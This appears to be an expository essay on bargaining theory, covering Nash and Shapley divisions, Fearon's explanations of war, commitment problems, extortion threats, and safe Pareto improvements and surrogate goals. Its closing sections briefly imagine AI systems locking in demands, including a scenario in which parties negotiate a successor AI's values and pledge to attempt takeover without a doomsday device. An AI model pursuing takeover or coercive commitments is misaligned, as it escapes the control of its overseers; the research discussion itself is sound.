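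The equal division becomes stable if a pair can expect no more than 66.7 from fighting. Losses from fighting may be enough to ensure this. If war destroyed 26% of the prize, a pair with a 90% chance of victory would expect only 66.6. Large gains from compromise could also make an equal division stable. If a deal among all three were worth at least 135 points, while a pair could still expect only 90 from fighting, each faction could receive at least 45 and no pair would gain by leaving.

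The Shapley value selects a single division whether or not the core is empty. It gives each faction the average amount that faction adds to the alliance's expected utility when the factions join one at a time, taken over all possible orders of joining. The three equal factions get 33.3 points each.

The Shapley value gives each faction its average contribution to a coalition's expected winnings, taken over every order in which the factions could join. Suppose A, B and C compete for a total of 100. A has an even chance against B and C together, while A and either ally would beat the other 90% of the time, so B or C alone can expect 10. If they join in the order B, A, C, then B contributes 10, A contributes 80 by raising the total to 90, and C contributes the last 10. Averaged over all six orders, A contributes 60 and B and C contribute 20 each. A division based on these contributions can be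 unstable, because B and C together get only 40 but could expect 50 by fighting A.

Tomasik notes that the Shapley value lies in the core if the game is convex, meaning that a faction adds more to a larger alliance. With three equal factions, the first to join adds 10, the second 80 and the third 10, so the game isn't convex. If fighting were so destructive that a single faction expected 10 and a pair expected 40, the contributions would be 10, 30 and 60, which would make the game convex and the equal division stable. Tomasik doubts that real situations are always like this.

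Roth (1978), in *The Nash Solution and the Utility of Bargaining*, found a link between the two main solutions. He asked how much the opportunity to bargain is worth to someone who is neutral about strategic risk, meaning the uncertainty over how the bargaining will turn out. The answer is the Shapley value if the parties can make side payments and Nash's solution if they can't.

Theorists have not agreed on a single rule for dividing gains among several factions when utility can't be transferred between them. Tomasik cites Sergiu Hart's comparison of three proposals, by Harsanyi in 1963, Shapley in 1969, and Maschler and Owen in 1992, which can lead to three different divisions. He suggests that one might eventually become a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too.

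### Might and right

All these solutions start from what each party could get without a deal. In a struggle for power, this rewards strength, however bad a faction's aims are and however few people share them. If the welfarists made up 80% of the population but had only a 20% chance of winning, Nash's solution would still give them 33 points, whereas a rule that gave everyone an equal say would give the welfarists most of the control.

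Kıbrıs reports a more general criticism, which he associates with the economist John Roemer, that Nash's model treats two negotiations as the same problem if they have the same possible payoffs and disagreement point. One faction might owe its 80% chance of winning to broad public support and another to stolen weapons, but the model gives both the same deal.

A party's odds of winning do not necessarily reflect what it contributes. In the production model from *Economics of Conflict*, the less productive party gives up less by making weapons, so it makes more of them. If both parties have equal resources and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the weapons, a party four times as productive as its rival has a one-in-three chance of winning. Garfinkel and Skaperdas think this helps explain why, for much of history, the richest people were warriors or had power over warriors.

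Tomasik replies that weighting by power is unavoidable. On his curve, ecologists who expect 80 points from fighting have no reason to accept a deal that gives each side 61.8.

That argument justifies the floors but not any particular division above them. The ecologists would accept any deal that gave the welfarists up to 44.7 points, more than twice what the welfarists expect from fighting. A norm that favoured the weaker side could therefore make a large difference without giving the stronger side a reason to fight. Rules that depend less on strength can also reduce the incentive to arm.

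The floors depend on what happens when talks fail. If disagreement led to a binding majority vote, the welfarists, with 80% of the population, would have the stronger position. Institutions that replace fighting with voting can therefore make the floors fairer, but only if those who would win a fight accept the result of the vote.

Whether power-weighting is an objection to Nash's solution depends on how the solution is used. Kıbrıs distinguishes between using a bargaining rule to predict what negotiators will do and using it to recommend a settlement, as an arbitrator might. A prediction can be correct even if the outcome is unjust, but anyone recommending a settlement needs a reason to treat the disagreement point as a legitimate starting point, and none of Nash's axioms provides one.

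Peter Vanderschraaf (2018) instead treats fair solutions to bargaining problems as conventions, which people can arrive at through learning and focal points. But people may have several conventions to choose from. In an experiment reported in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, bargaining became harder when one party bore a risk that the other did not, apparently because the players had competing ideas of what was fair.

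### Settling now or later

A faction that expects to grow may do better by waiting to compromise. Tomasik thinks the terms of a compromise should reflect each side's potential for growth as well as its present resources. The movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small, but he expects it to grow and would not want it to settle early for too little.

On his curve, Nash's solution gives the welfarists 33 points if they have a 20% chance of winning and 52 if they have a 40% chance. If both sides know that the welfarists' chance will rise to 40% before any contest, the welfarists should demand 52 today. They have a reason to wait only if the ecologists don't believe the forecast or insist on terms that match the welfarists' present strength. A side that expects to lose power may also be tempted to fight early.

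A faction may also fail to grow. Tomasik compares its decision to that of a start-up considering a buyout. In 2010 Groupon turned down a $5.75 billion offer from Google, and by 2012 its market value was below that. Suppose the welfarists are equally likely to reach a 40% chance of winning or to lose all their influence. If they wait and then settle on Nash's terms, they can expect 26 points on average, less than the 33 they could get now. The ecologists would also expect less from waiting, 86 points instead of 89, so both sides should settle before they find out. If the ecologists would offer no more than 33 points today, the welfarists would gain by waiting only if their chance of growing were above about 64%.

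A faction in decline has the opposite incentive. Tomasik imagines a farmer who supports slavery and doesn't want anyone to change his mind. Supporters of slavery have so little power that a compromise based on each side's power would be more than 99% against slavery, so the farmer might do well to let his opponents try to persuade him in return for something small, such as a couple of shirts.

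## If a settlement is better for everyone, why do rivals still fight?

In Fearon's example, two sides dispute $100, and war would cost each of them $20. If the odds are even, war is worth $30 to each side, so both prefer any split between $30 and $70 to fighting. If each side is instead certain that it would win, each values war at $80. No deal is possible then, because settling would take $160 and there is only $100 to divide.

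When rivals disagree about their odds of winning, at least one side must be wrong. Fearon adopts the game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that fully rational parties with the same information will reach the same estimate of the odds. Leaders may disagree because of patriotic overconfidence, or because the question is too complicated for them. But leaders who reason perfectly can disagree only if each knows something the other doesn't, such as how good its troops are or what an ally will do. If they shared this information, their estimates would converge and they could find a split that both prefer to war. A full explanation of why they fight must therefore include what stops them from sharing it.

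### Why talking may not help

Fearon argues that each side has a reason to bluff because it wants good terms as well as peace. Suppose A and B dispute $100 and agree that each has an even chance of winning. War would cost A $20, but A doesn't know what it would cost B. A resolute B would lose only $5 by fighting, so it would reject anything less than $45. A reluctant B would lose $35, so it would accept as little as $15.

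A makes one final demand. It can ask for $55, which either kind of B will accept, or $85, which only a reluctant B will accept. A resolute B would fight over the larger demand, and A would then expect $30. If A thinks B is 60% likely to be reluctant, demanding $85 is worth an average of $63 to A, so A demands it and runs a 40% risk of war. A would ask for $55 only if it thought the chance that B is reluctant was below about 45%.

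Both sides in this example agree about their relative strength. Fearon uses a similar model to show that war doesn't require a disagreement about who is stronger, contrary to a well-known argument by the historian Geoffrey Blainey.

B cannot credibly tell A how much war would cost B, because a reluctant B would gain $30 if A took it for a resolute one. Both kinds of B would therefore claim to be resolute, and A would learn nothing. Fearon proves for his model that statements that cost nothing to make change neither A's demand nor the risk of war, provided A does not choose its demand at random.

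A government can show its resolve more convincingly by mobilising troops, signing an alliance or making a public threat that would embarrass it at home if it backed down. Such an action conveys resolve only if a reluctant government would hesitate to copy it. Actions that might start a war often meet this condition, because the governments that fear war least are the most willing to take them. Rivals may therefore have to risk war to show that they would fight, and Fearon notes that this kind of signalling can make war more likely.

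He finds both bluffing and the suspicion of bluffing in the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave such warnings little weight. Their secretary of state had written three days earlier that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor also wanted to hide how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans, because that support would make Germany look like the aggressor. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do, and the British foreign secretary may not have realised until 29 July that Germany needed a stronger warning.

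Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, secrecy was the larger obstacle to a settlement. Russian leaders were almost sure they would win, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. Russia would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this, and Japan would have hurt its chances by explaining how it planned to win. Russia refused a series of Japanese compromises because it thought Japan would not dare to attack.

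A party may also fight to influence others who are watching. Fearon suggests that a small state or group may fight a losing war against a large neighbour to gain a reputation for being hard to subdue, and names Finland and the Chechens as possible examples. Such a party might reject terms in the current dispute that are better than war, because accepting them would invite further demands.

Powell doubts that private information can explain long wars, because fighting reveals what each side can do. He cites Fearon's later observation that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve. Yet of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 lasted at least ten.

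Powell also argues that Britain went to war with Germany after becoming more certain about Hitler's aims, because it was unwilling to give him a free hand in the east. This example is less clear, because Hitler was uncertain about Britain. In August 1939 he postponed the attack on Poland while he tried to keep Britain out of the war, and on the eve of the invasion he still expected Britain not to act. Powell accepts that the evidence from before the summer of 1940 also fits the view that Hitler gambled on British weakness. It is harder to explain that summer's air offensive against Britain as such a gamble, since Britain had already refused to come to terms.

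### Promises that would not be kept

Even parties that know everything about each other may fight if one has good reason to expect the other to break a deal. Suppose A and B can divide a prize of 100 in each of two periods. B has a 90% chance of winning a war now, but only a 20% chance in the second period. Each side loses 20 if they fight now or 10 if they fight later, and a victory now secures the prize in both periods. Both sides value resources linearly and care equally about the two periods.

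If they fight now, B expects 0.9 × 200 − 20 = 160 and A expects 0.1 × 200 − 20 = 0. Both would do better with a peaceful division that gave B 170 and A 30. For B to get 170, A would have to give up the entire first prize and 70 of the second. But by the second period A could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from war, so it would refuse to settle for 30. B can therefore count on no more than 30 in the second period and 130 in total, so it does better to attack now and expect 160.

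This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that everyone prefers to fighting fails because someone would later gain by breaking it. Fearon emphasises that the declining side, B in the example, fights now to avoid the terms it would have to accept in the second period, not because it fears being attacked then. A and B would settle that period peacefully. He interprets the 1991 Gulf War this way. Control of more oil would have given Iraq lasting bargaining power over the United States, which relied on oil imports, even though Iraq was not going to invade it.

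Powell shows that, in general, peace breaks down if the rising side's expected payoff from war will grow by more than the two sides would save by not fighting now. In the example, A's payoff from war will rise from 0 to 70, but peace saves only 40, the combined cost of a war in the first period. If B's chance of winning fell only to 50%, A's payoff from war would rise to 40, and B could get 160 from peace, exactly what it expects from war. With any smaller decline, the two sides could settle.

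The rising side can avoid the war in some ways. McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, point out that it could borrow to compensate its rival up front. If A borrowed 35 and gave B 135 in the first period, B would end up with 165, and A would keep 35 after repaying the loan. A would need a lender who trusted it to repay. A could also give up enough of its future strength to keep B's later chance of winning above 50%. Fearon thinks this may explain why European states that gained territory used to compensate their rivals.

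### Surprise attacks and strategic ground

Commitment problems can arise without any long-term change in strength if attacking first gives an advantage. Fearon compares the parties to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If a surprise attack in the dispute over $100 wins 75% of the time, it is worth $55 to either side, and no split gives both sides that much. If it won 65% of the time, it would be worth $45, and any split that gives each side at least $45 would keep both from attacking.

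Powell sees the advantage of striking first as another shift in power, because a side that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first. Fearon doubts that this advantage often causes war by itself, since the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks it more often narrows the range of safe deals, which makes other obstacles harder to overcome.

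Rivals may also bargain over a source of military strength, such as the Golan Heights. A side that gives up some high ground becomes weaker and may face further demands. Powell explains that, in a later model of Fearon's, this risk never leads the weaker side to fight as long as small concessions cause only small changes in strength. It concedes a little at a time, and at each step the terms are as good for it as war.

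A mountain pass or river can upset this process by suddenly changing each side's chance of winning. Powell considers a case where the side that must make concessions has all the bargaining power. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize, the chance of winning must jump by at least d/(1 − d) to guarantee a war. If war destroys 20% of the prize, the jump must be at least 25 percentage points, which he considers unlikely. A much smaller jump can be enough if the side demanding concessions has the bargaining power.

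### Leaders who gain from war

A country or movement may reject a good settlement because its leaders have different interests from the group as a whole. In a model by Powell, war improves the ruling party's chances of staying in power. Suppose two countries dispute a prize of 100, war destroys 10, and each has an even chance of winning. In one country, whichever party is in power takes 90% of what the country has, and the other party gets 10%. The current ruling party has a 50% chance of keeping power after a settlement and 90% after a victory.

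An even settlement is worth 25 to the ruling party, because it has an equal chance of getting 45 or 5. War is worth 0.5 × 90 × (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), or about 37. The ruling party will therefore prefer war unless a settlement gives its country at least about 74 of the 100. But the other country expects 45 from war, so it will concede no more than 55.

The first country as a whole also expects only 45 from war, so it would do better with the even settlement. The opposition could offer the ruling party a larger share of the peaceful income if the ruling party loses power. But once in office, the opposition would have no reason to hand over that share.

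### Prizes that cannot be divided

If a dispute has only two possible outcomes, such as which of two princes takes a throne, neither may be acceptable to both sides. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it explains many wars, because most disputes cover several issues and one side can usually compensate the other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley considered buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

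The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over who should be king of Spain. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns, but Fearon observes that this would have broken too many conventions to work in Spain. He thinks that when a prize is indivisible, the cause is usually domestic politics rather than the prize itself. Powell mentions other scholars who think territory can seem impossible to divide because of how rivals justify their claims or how long the dispute has lasted.

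Powell rejects indivisibility as a separate cause of war. A lottery with the same odds as war would be better for both sides, but a commitment problem prevents it, because the loser of the draw could still fight. Powell compares this to arbitration. Two parties to a contract dispute can save the cost of a trial if an arbitrator is about as likely as a court to favour each of them, but they save nothing if the loser can still go to court.

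Some people accept an unfavourable result even when nothing forces them to. *Commitment problems in conflict resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment in which a dissatisfied party could ignore the outcome of a peaceful procedure and start a conflict. Participants often kept to the outcome. Groups that had chosen the procedure kept to its outcome more reliably, but only if they had to pay a fee to choose it. Paying may show that someone intends to keep the agreement, or the fee may put off people who don't.

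In the working-paper version, Kimbrough and Rubin (2013) report that conflict was more common when choosing the procedure carried a fee than when the procedure was free or compulsory. A fee may help identify trustworthy partners, but it is a poor way to bring everyone to a settlement.

### Fighting to escape the cost of peace

In Skaperdas's repeated contests, two equally strong rivals may fight because victory ends the need to arm. Garfinkel and Skaperdas had already made this argument in 2000. McBride and Skaperdas use a simpler version in which each side's spending on arms is fixed. Suppose that in every period the prize is 100 and each side must spend 10 on arms. A war destroys 20 of the current prize and permanently eliminates the loser.

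At even odds, each side loses an average of 10 in goods by going to war, but saves 10 on arms in every later period, because the winner no longer needs them and the loser can no longer buy them. If there is always a probability c of another period, the expected number of later periods is c/(1 − c), so war is better for both sides if c is above 50%. At 75%, they can expect three more periods, so each saves 30 on arms and loses 10 from the fighting. Borrowing doesn't solve this problem, because both sides would still have to pay for arms.

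Political leaders have considered this trade-off. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States into war or some form of dictatorship. He wondered whether the country might then have a duty to start the war at the best moment. The United States kept paying for deterrence instead, so the letter shows that he considered this reasoning, not that it decided his policy.

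McBride and Skaperdas tested the prediction in a laboratory. Participants chose between settling for a guaranteed payoff and fighting for an uncertain one, and the experimenters varied how likely the game was to continue. Participants fought more often when the game was more likely to continue, especially compared with a one-round game.

In the game, a defeated player could not retaliate and the players could not agree to disarm. McBride and Skaperdas argue that these assumptions are realistic for many armed rivals. They note that very few countries spend less than 1% of national income on their armed forces. The experiment supports their prediction about what people do under these rules, but it can't show how often real wars begin for this reason.

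### When only the richer side wants war

Unequal rivals may disagree about whether to settle. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018), *Problems of Commitment in Arming and War*, two parties turn their resources into weapons or goods and then compete for the goods. War does more damage to the loser's goods than to the winner's. Suppose one party has 90 units of resources and the other 10. A settlement would divide all the goods in proportion to weapons, while a war would leave the winner with its own goods and destroy everything the loser had made.

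If the two parties expect to settle, the poorer party puts all 10 of its units into weapons and the richer party puts in about 22. The richer party then ends up with 47 units of goods and the poorer party with 22. If they expect war, the poorer party has less reason to arm, because it can't capture the richer party's goods. It puts about 4 units into weapons, and the richer party puts in 16. The richer party can then expect 58 units of goods, and the poorer party about 1.

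Before either side arms, the richer party would therefore like to rule out a settlement, even though it would prefer to settle once both had armed for war. This reverses the usual commitment problem, because here the ability to make a binding commitment can cause the war. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that the poorer party can sometimes buy peace by handing over resources beforehand, even though this makes the two more unequal. They also expect a party that wants war to sabotage negotiations, which would make outside mediation less effective.

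### Fighting at a loss

People also fight when they can expect to do better by giving in. Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti (2019), in *Prospect Theory, Fairness, and the Escalation of Conflict at Negotiation Impasse*, studied this with 316 students at the University of Jena. In each pair, a defender and a provoker bargained over 200 units, each worth €0.07. If they failed to agree, the defender kept all 200 and the provoker got 10. The provoker could accept this or escalate. Escalating cost both players money and gave the provoker a chance to win 80 of the defender's units.

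The experimenters varied the cost of escalation and the provoker's chance of winning. In some sessions a random draw decided the result of escalation, and in others each player received the average payoff from such a draw.

| Cost to each player | Provoker's chance of winning | Provoker's average payoff | Escalation rate, random result | Escalation rate, certain result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 56 | 89% | 83% |
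| 58 | 70% | 8 | 73% | 48% |
| 10 | 10% | 8 | 64% | 48% |

In the last two rows, accepting the impasse earns the provoker 10 units, 2 more than escalating earns on average. Most provokers still escalated when the result was random, and nearly half did when it was certain. The defender lost 114 units from escalation when it was expensive and 18 when it was cheap.

Miettinen and colleagues suggest that people experience being behind as a loss and will take risks to reduce it. This fits the higher escalation rates when the result was random. The theory also predicts more escalation in the second row than in the third, because the players' payoffs are more likely to end up close together in the second. The overall difference between the two rows was not statistically significant, so the theory explains people's willingness to take risks better than it explains their response to inequality.

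Average earnings were only €11.50, and provokers had to decide whether to escalate before they knew if the negotiations had failed. Some might have been less willing to pay for revenge if they had faced an actual impasse. But a negotiator who expects the other side to accept anything better than fighting could easily demand too much. Players settled most often when escalation was expensive, which suggests they recognised this danger.

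### What makes a deal hold

Repeated dealings can give both sides a reason to keep an agreement. Suppose two parties split $100 evenly in each round, but either can seize the whole sum once. The victim would then fight in every later round, leaving each party with an average of $30 per round. A cheater would gain $50 now and lose $20 in each later round, so neither party cheats if the chance of another round is above about 71%. This no longer holds if the cheater can eliminate the victim. The cheater would then get $100 in every round, and a longer future would make cheating more profitable. Fearon makes this point about the gunslingers, who can't retaliate if they are killed by a shot in the back.

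A similar problem makes civil wars especially hard to settle. Peace usually requires the rebels to disarm, and the government could then break its promises. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter found that 20% of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 55% of wars between states. Talks succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms and usually failed when none did.

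Outside powers may prefer to guarantee agreements that were already likely to last, so Walter's comparison may overstate the effect of their guarantees. Her data also end with the Cold War, and negotiated endings became more common in the following decade. But her explanation fits the problem of A and B. Rebels who disband their army can no longer make the government keep its word, so they need someone else to do it.

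A deal can also leave each side able to defend its share. Former rebels might keep some of their troops, command part of a joint army or hold a veto over major decisions. In the two-period example, B would accept peace if such an arrangement kept its later chance of winning above 50%. But both sides then remain armed, and the cost of staying armed can become a reason to fight.

Elections offer a less burdensome form of protection, because a party that loses power has a chance to regain it. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), the political scientist Adam Przeworski argued that losers accept election results when they expect to do better by competing again than by rebelling. Suppose control of the government is worth 100 in each of two terms. The party that loses the first election could revolt, which would give it a 40% chance of controlling both terms but lose it 20 whether or not it won.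 The expected value of revolting is 0.4 × 200 − 20 = 60.

If the loser accepts the result and has an even chance in the next election, it can expect at least 50 from the second term. It will therefore accept defeat as long as the winner leaves it more than 10 in the first. If the winner instead rigged the next election so that the loser could expect only 20 from the second term, the winner would have to leave it more than 40 in the first to prevent a revolt.

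## Can the chance to bargain leave someone worse off?

In the earlier examples, the chance to make a deal could hurt a party only by encouraging both sides to arm. Apart from that, a party could turn down bad terms and fall back on what it expected from the contest. It loses that protection if the other side can make the outcome without a deal worse for it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares a great deal about animals being mistreated and Alice doesn't. Alice commits to mistreating many animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value at all. Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice, whether he refuses and the animals suffer or he agrees and loses the resources.

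That comparison distinguishes a threat from an offer. An offer gives Bob a new option and lets him carry on as before if he declines, whereas Alice's threat prevents him from carrying on as before.

Comparing a deal with a world in which the other party never existed can mislead when that party would have done harm anyway. Suppose Bob pays a farmer to stop keeping hens in cages. Without the farmer there would be no caged hens, but the farmer keeps them to sell eggs and isn't threatening Bob. Similarly, each rival for power would have had everything if the other had never existed. In such cases, the better baseline is what the other party would do if it had no hope of a concession, which for rivals is to compete for power. Alice has no reason of her own to mistreat animals, so her demand is a threat under either baseline. But motives can be hard to observe, as with the meat eater in a moral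 trade who may only want to be paid to stop.

### Choosing threats before bargaining

In Nash's 1953 model, bargaining has two stages. Each party first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if the talks fail. These threats determine the disagreement point, and the parties then divide the gains over that point according to Nash's bargaining solution.

Suppose two rivals would each get 50 points from a contest, while a deal would give them 120 points to divide as they like. The deal adds 20 points, so splitting the gain equally gives each side 60. Now suppose one side can commit to an outcome worth 45 to itself and 0 to the other if they reach no deal. A deal then adds 75 points, and splitting that gain equally gives the threatener 45 + 37.5 = 82.5 and the target 37.5. The target gets 12.5 points less than it expected from the contest, but it still accepts because refusing would leave it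 with nothing.

If the total to be shared is T and the disagreement point is (d₁, d₂), the first party gets

(T + d₁ − d₂)/2

Only the difference between d₁ and d₂ affects the split. Carrying out the threat would take 5 points from the threatener and 50 from the target, which widens the difference by 45 and moves 22.5 points from the target to the threatener. Any threat that would hurt the target more than the threatener therefore improves the threatener's terms.

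The target may be able to threaten back. Suppose each side can threaten an action that lowers its own score by 5 points and the other side's by 50. If talks fail and both carry out their threats, both end up at −5, which is worse than total defeat. The threats offset each other in the bargaining, so an agreement again gives each side 60, but both lose much more if they fail to agree.

A threat like this needs a binding commitment, because carrying it out after the target refuses leaves the threatener with 45 points instead of the 50 it could expect from the contest. A target that expects the threatener to back down can safely refuse. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) extend Nash's approach to parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that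 setting than in Nash's one-time game.

### When threats are carried out

The parties in Nash's model always reach a deal, so threats change who gets what but destroy nothing. Real targets may refuse because they doubt the threat or object to giving in. If the talks fail with probability q, the threatener expects 82.5 − 37.5q, which is more than the 60 it could get without a threat as long as q is below 60%. But the two sides together expect 120 − 75q, which falls below the contest's total of 100 once q is above about 27%. If half of all threats fail, the threatener expects about 64 points and the target about 19, so the threatener still gains by making the threat even though the two sides would have more between them if they fought.

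The loss can be much larger if the threatener uses resources to produce what the target most wants to prevent. A rival that wins a contest usually uses the prize for its own aims, which may be worthless to the loser without being terrible. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that on many moral views, bad outcomes weigh more than good ones. Some views give priority to preventing suffering. Others count the good and the bad separately, and place an upper limit on how good the world can be but no comparable limit on how bad. Some bad things may also take far fewer resources to produce than any good that would make up for them.

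Suppose the target thinks that spending resources on causing suffering is 50 times as bad as spending the same amount ideally is good. If a compromise raises the target's score from 50 to 60, threateners cancel the gain by spending 0.2% of all resources on carrying out threats. If they spend 1.2%, the score falls to zero. A party that gave good and bad uses equal weight would lose only 0.2 points in the first case and 1.2 in the second.

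Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with good values may be less willing to threaten others, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. They do not estimate how likely this is, and they say they have not looked into the problem closely. There is little public research on it, partly because researchers worry that spreading knowledge about threats could encourage people to make them.

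### Refusing to give in

If Alice knows that Bob will never give in, she has nothing to gain by threatening him. A policy of refusal therefore works best when potential threateners can see it before they commit to a threat.

When threateners can't tell which targets will refuse, the success of refusing depends on how many targets do it. In the example with 120 points, a threatener still gains as long as fewer than 60% refuse. If only 40% refuse, those who refuse get nothing, while those who give in keep 37.5 points. Widespread refusal would protect everyone, but until enough others refuse, each target may do better by giving in.

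Timing creates a further problem. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI systems that each commit a successor to demanding 60% of a resource. If verifying each other's commitments takes time, both may be locked in before they discover the conflict. Either could promise to back down if it found an incompatible commitment, but the other could exploit this promise by demanding more. Timing can also undermine a policy of refusing to give in to threats. If Alice commits to a threat before she learns that Bob will refuse, she will carry it out even though it gains her nothing.

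*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that advanced AI systems might be able to verify each other's decision procedures. This transparency could make cooperative commitments easier to trust, but it could also make aggressive commitments more credible and therefore more attractive.

### Outlawing threats

Within a country, a law can punish people like Alice. Rivals with no government above them would have to agree to such a law and find a way to enforce it.

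Two sides with equally strong threats should both want a ban on threats. Each gets 60 points from a deal with or without threats, and the ban protects both if the talks fail. If only one side can make an effective threat, it gets 82.5 points without the ban and 60 with it. It would ask for 22.5 points in return for signing, the same amount the target would have lost to the threat. The rivals might find it easier to agree on a ban before they know which of them will be able to threaten the other.

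Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that groups with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, or that such a system would be stable. A court would also have to decide whether someone was threatening harm or merely refusing to give up something they would have done anyway.

### Making failure less harmful

Even if rivals can't prevent threats or incompatible demands, they may be able to agree in advance to make failed talks less destructive. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls such a change a safe Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every party at least as well off as they would be without it. The parties don't have to predict how the bargaining will go or agree on what would be fair.

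In their example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want a desert that contains oil. Each country leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which can send troops to demand the desert or keep them at home for defence. If only one country demands the desert, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. If both do, they fight a war that leaves each with −3.

A country could also send its leader to make the demand without troops. If both countries did this, there would be no war, and each would get 1. But neither commission would choose to go without troops, because an armed country could invade an unarmed one, gaining 5 and leaving its victim with −5.

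The countries therefore give their commissions new instructions. Neither commission may raise troops, but both must treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were a war worth −3 to each country. The payoffs below list Aliceland first.

| Who demands the desert | Result with troops | How the commissions score the new result | Actual result without troops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
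| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same scores as before, so they should make the same demands. The only change is that a harmless clash replaces the war. If they would have played the symmetric equilibrium, in which each demands the desert a quarter of the time, war would have broken out one time in 16. The new instructions then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

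Both countries can accept the new instructions even if they disagree about those odds. If Aliceland is sure that Bobbesia will back down, it expects 2 and would reject a deal that guaranteed each country 1. But it loses nothing by accepting the new instructions, because it still gets 2 if Bobbesia does back down.

The argument assumes that the commissions never choose an option if another would be better whatever the rival does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale used to measure payoffs. Each country's instructions must also apply only if the other country gives matching ones. Otherwise, one country could send troops against an unarmed rival.

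The commissions must follow the agreed scores. Suppose Aliceland secretly tells its commission to count a clash between leaders at its true value of 1. That commission will then always demand the desert, because doing so is now better whatever Bobbesia does. If Bobbesia's commission realises this, it will give way, because it prefers 0 to −3. A country that can't check the other's instructions therefore has a reason to refuse the arrangement. *Promises Made, Promises Kept (2025)* studies safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards.

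### Redirecting a threat

The idea began as a way to deflect threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed it in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann introduced the term "surrogate goal" in a 2017 blog post. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

A surrogate goal is a new aim that a party adopts so that others will threaten it instead of what the party originally cared about. Bob might hand his negotiations to an agent that cares as much about a pile of worthless plates as about the animals. If smashing the plates would be slightly easier for Alice than mistreating the animals, she should threaten the plates. If the talks then fail, she smashes the plates and leaves the animals unharmed.

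Bob remains as vulnerable to extortion as before, because his agent must be just as willing to make concessions to save the plates. In the example with 120 points, the target would still accept 37.5. But if a failed threat now did it no real harm, refusing would leave it with the 50 points it expects from the contest, so it would be tempted to refuse. The surrogate goal works only if Alice believes that Bob's agent will resist that temptation.

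Parties can also keep their original demands and change only what happens if those demands conflict. DiGiovanni imagines two parties negotiating over the values of a powerful AI system that will succeed them. One insists on a 50% share for its values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it is refused. Each could add a clause committing it to try to take over without using the device if their demands conflict and the other has a matching clause. In another version, both sides accept the result of a simulation instead of going to war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent but warns of important differences.

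### Would each side agree?

A party may be reluctant to propose a change even if it would make everyone better off once in place. The party might worry that its rival will bargain harder if the rival knows that a failure to agree will do less harm.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this problem with players who submit computer programs that can read each other's code. Each program has a default way of bargaining. If the defaults lead to a bad outcome and both programs propose the same improvement, they adopt it.

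In one example, two people can meet at one of three times. The first time is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, and the second reverses those values. The third is worth 1 to each, and both get 0 if they don't meet. If each insists on their favourite time, they don't meet, but programs that can renegotiate could switch to the third time.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that if a player believes others won't punish it for being willing to renegotiate, it expects to do at least as well with some program that renegotiates as it would without renegotiating. Under similar assumptions, players are willing to accept a fallback that gives each of them the lowest payoff that player gets anywhere on the frontier. For both people planning the meeting, that payoff is 1, the same as each would get by giving way completely, so the fallback doesn't reward stubbornness.

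This guarantee may offer little protection. If the parties can divide 120 points in any way, one end of the frontier gives the target nothing, so the guarantee is worth 0, which is no better than the threatened outcome in the earlier example. The guarantee helps only if carrying out the threat would leave the target worse off than complete surrender, as mistreating animals might do to Bob.

Expecting failed bargaining to be harmless can also lead a party to demand more before bargaining starts. DiGiovanni describes a party that demands 60% whether or not its rival takes part in the arrangement, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the rival would not. The prospect of the arrangement has made this party more aggressive. DiGiovanni thinks it is unclear whether rivals should refuse to deal with such a party. If they should, it may be important to adopt surrogate goals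 before making any other bargaining commitments.

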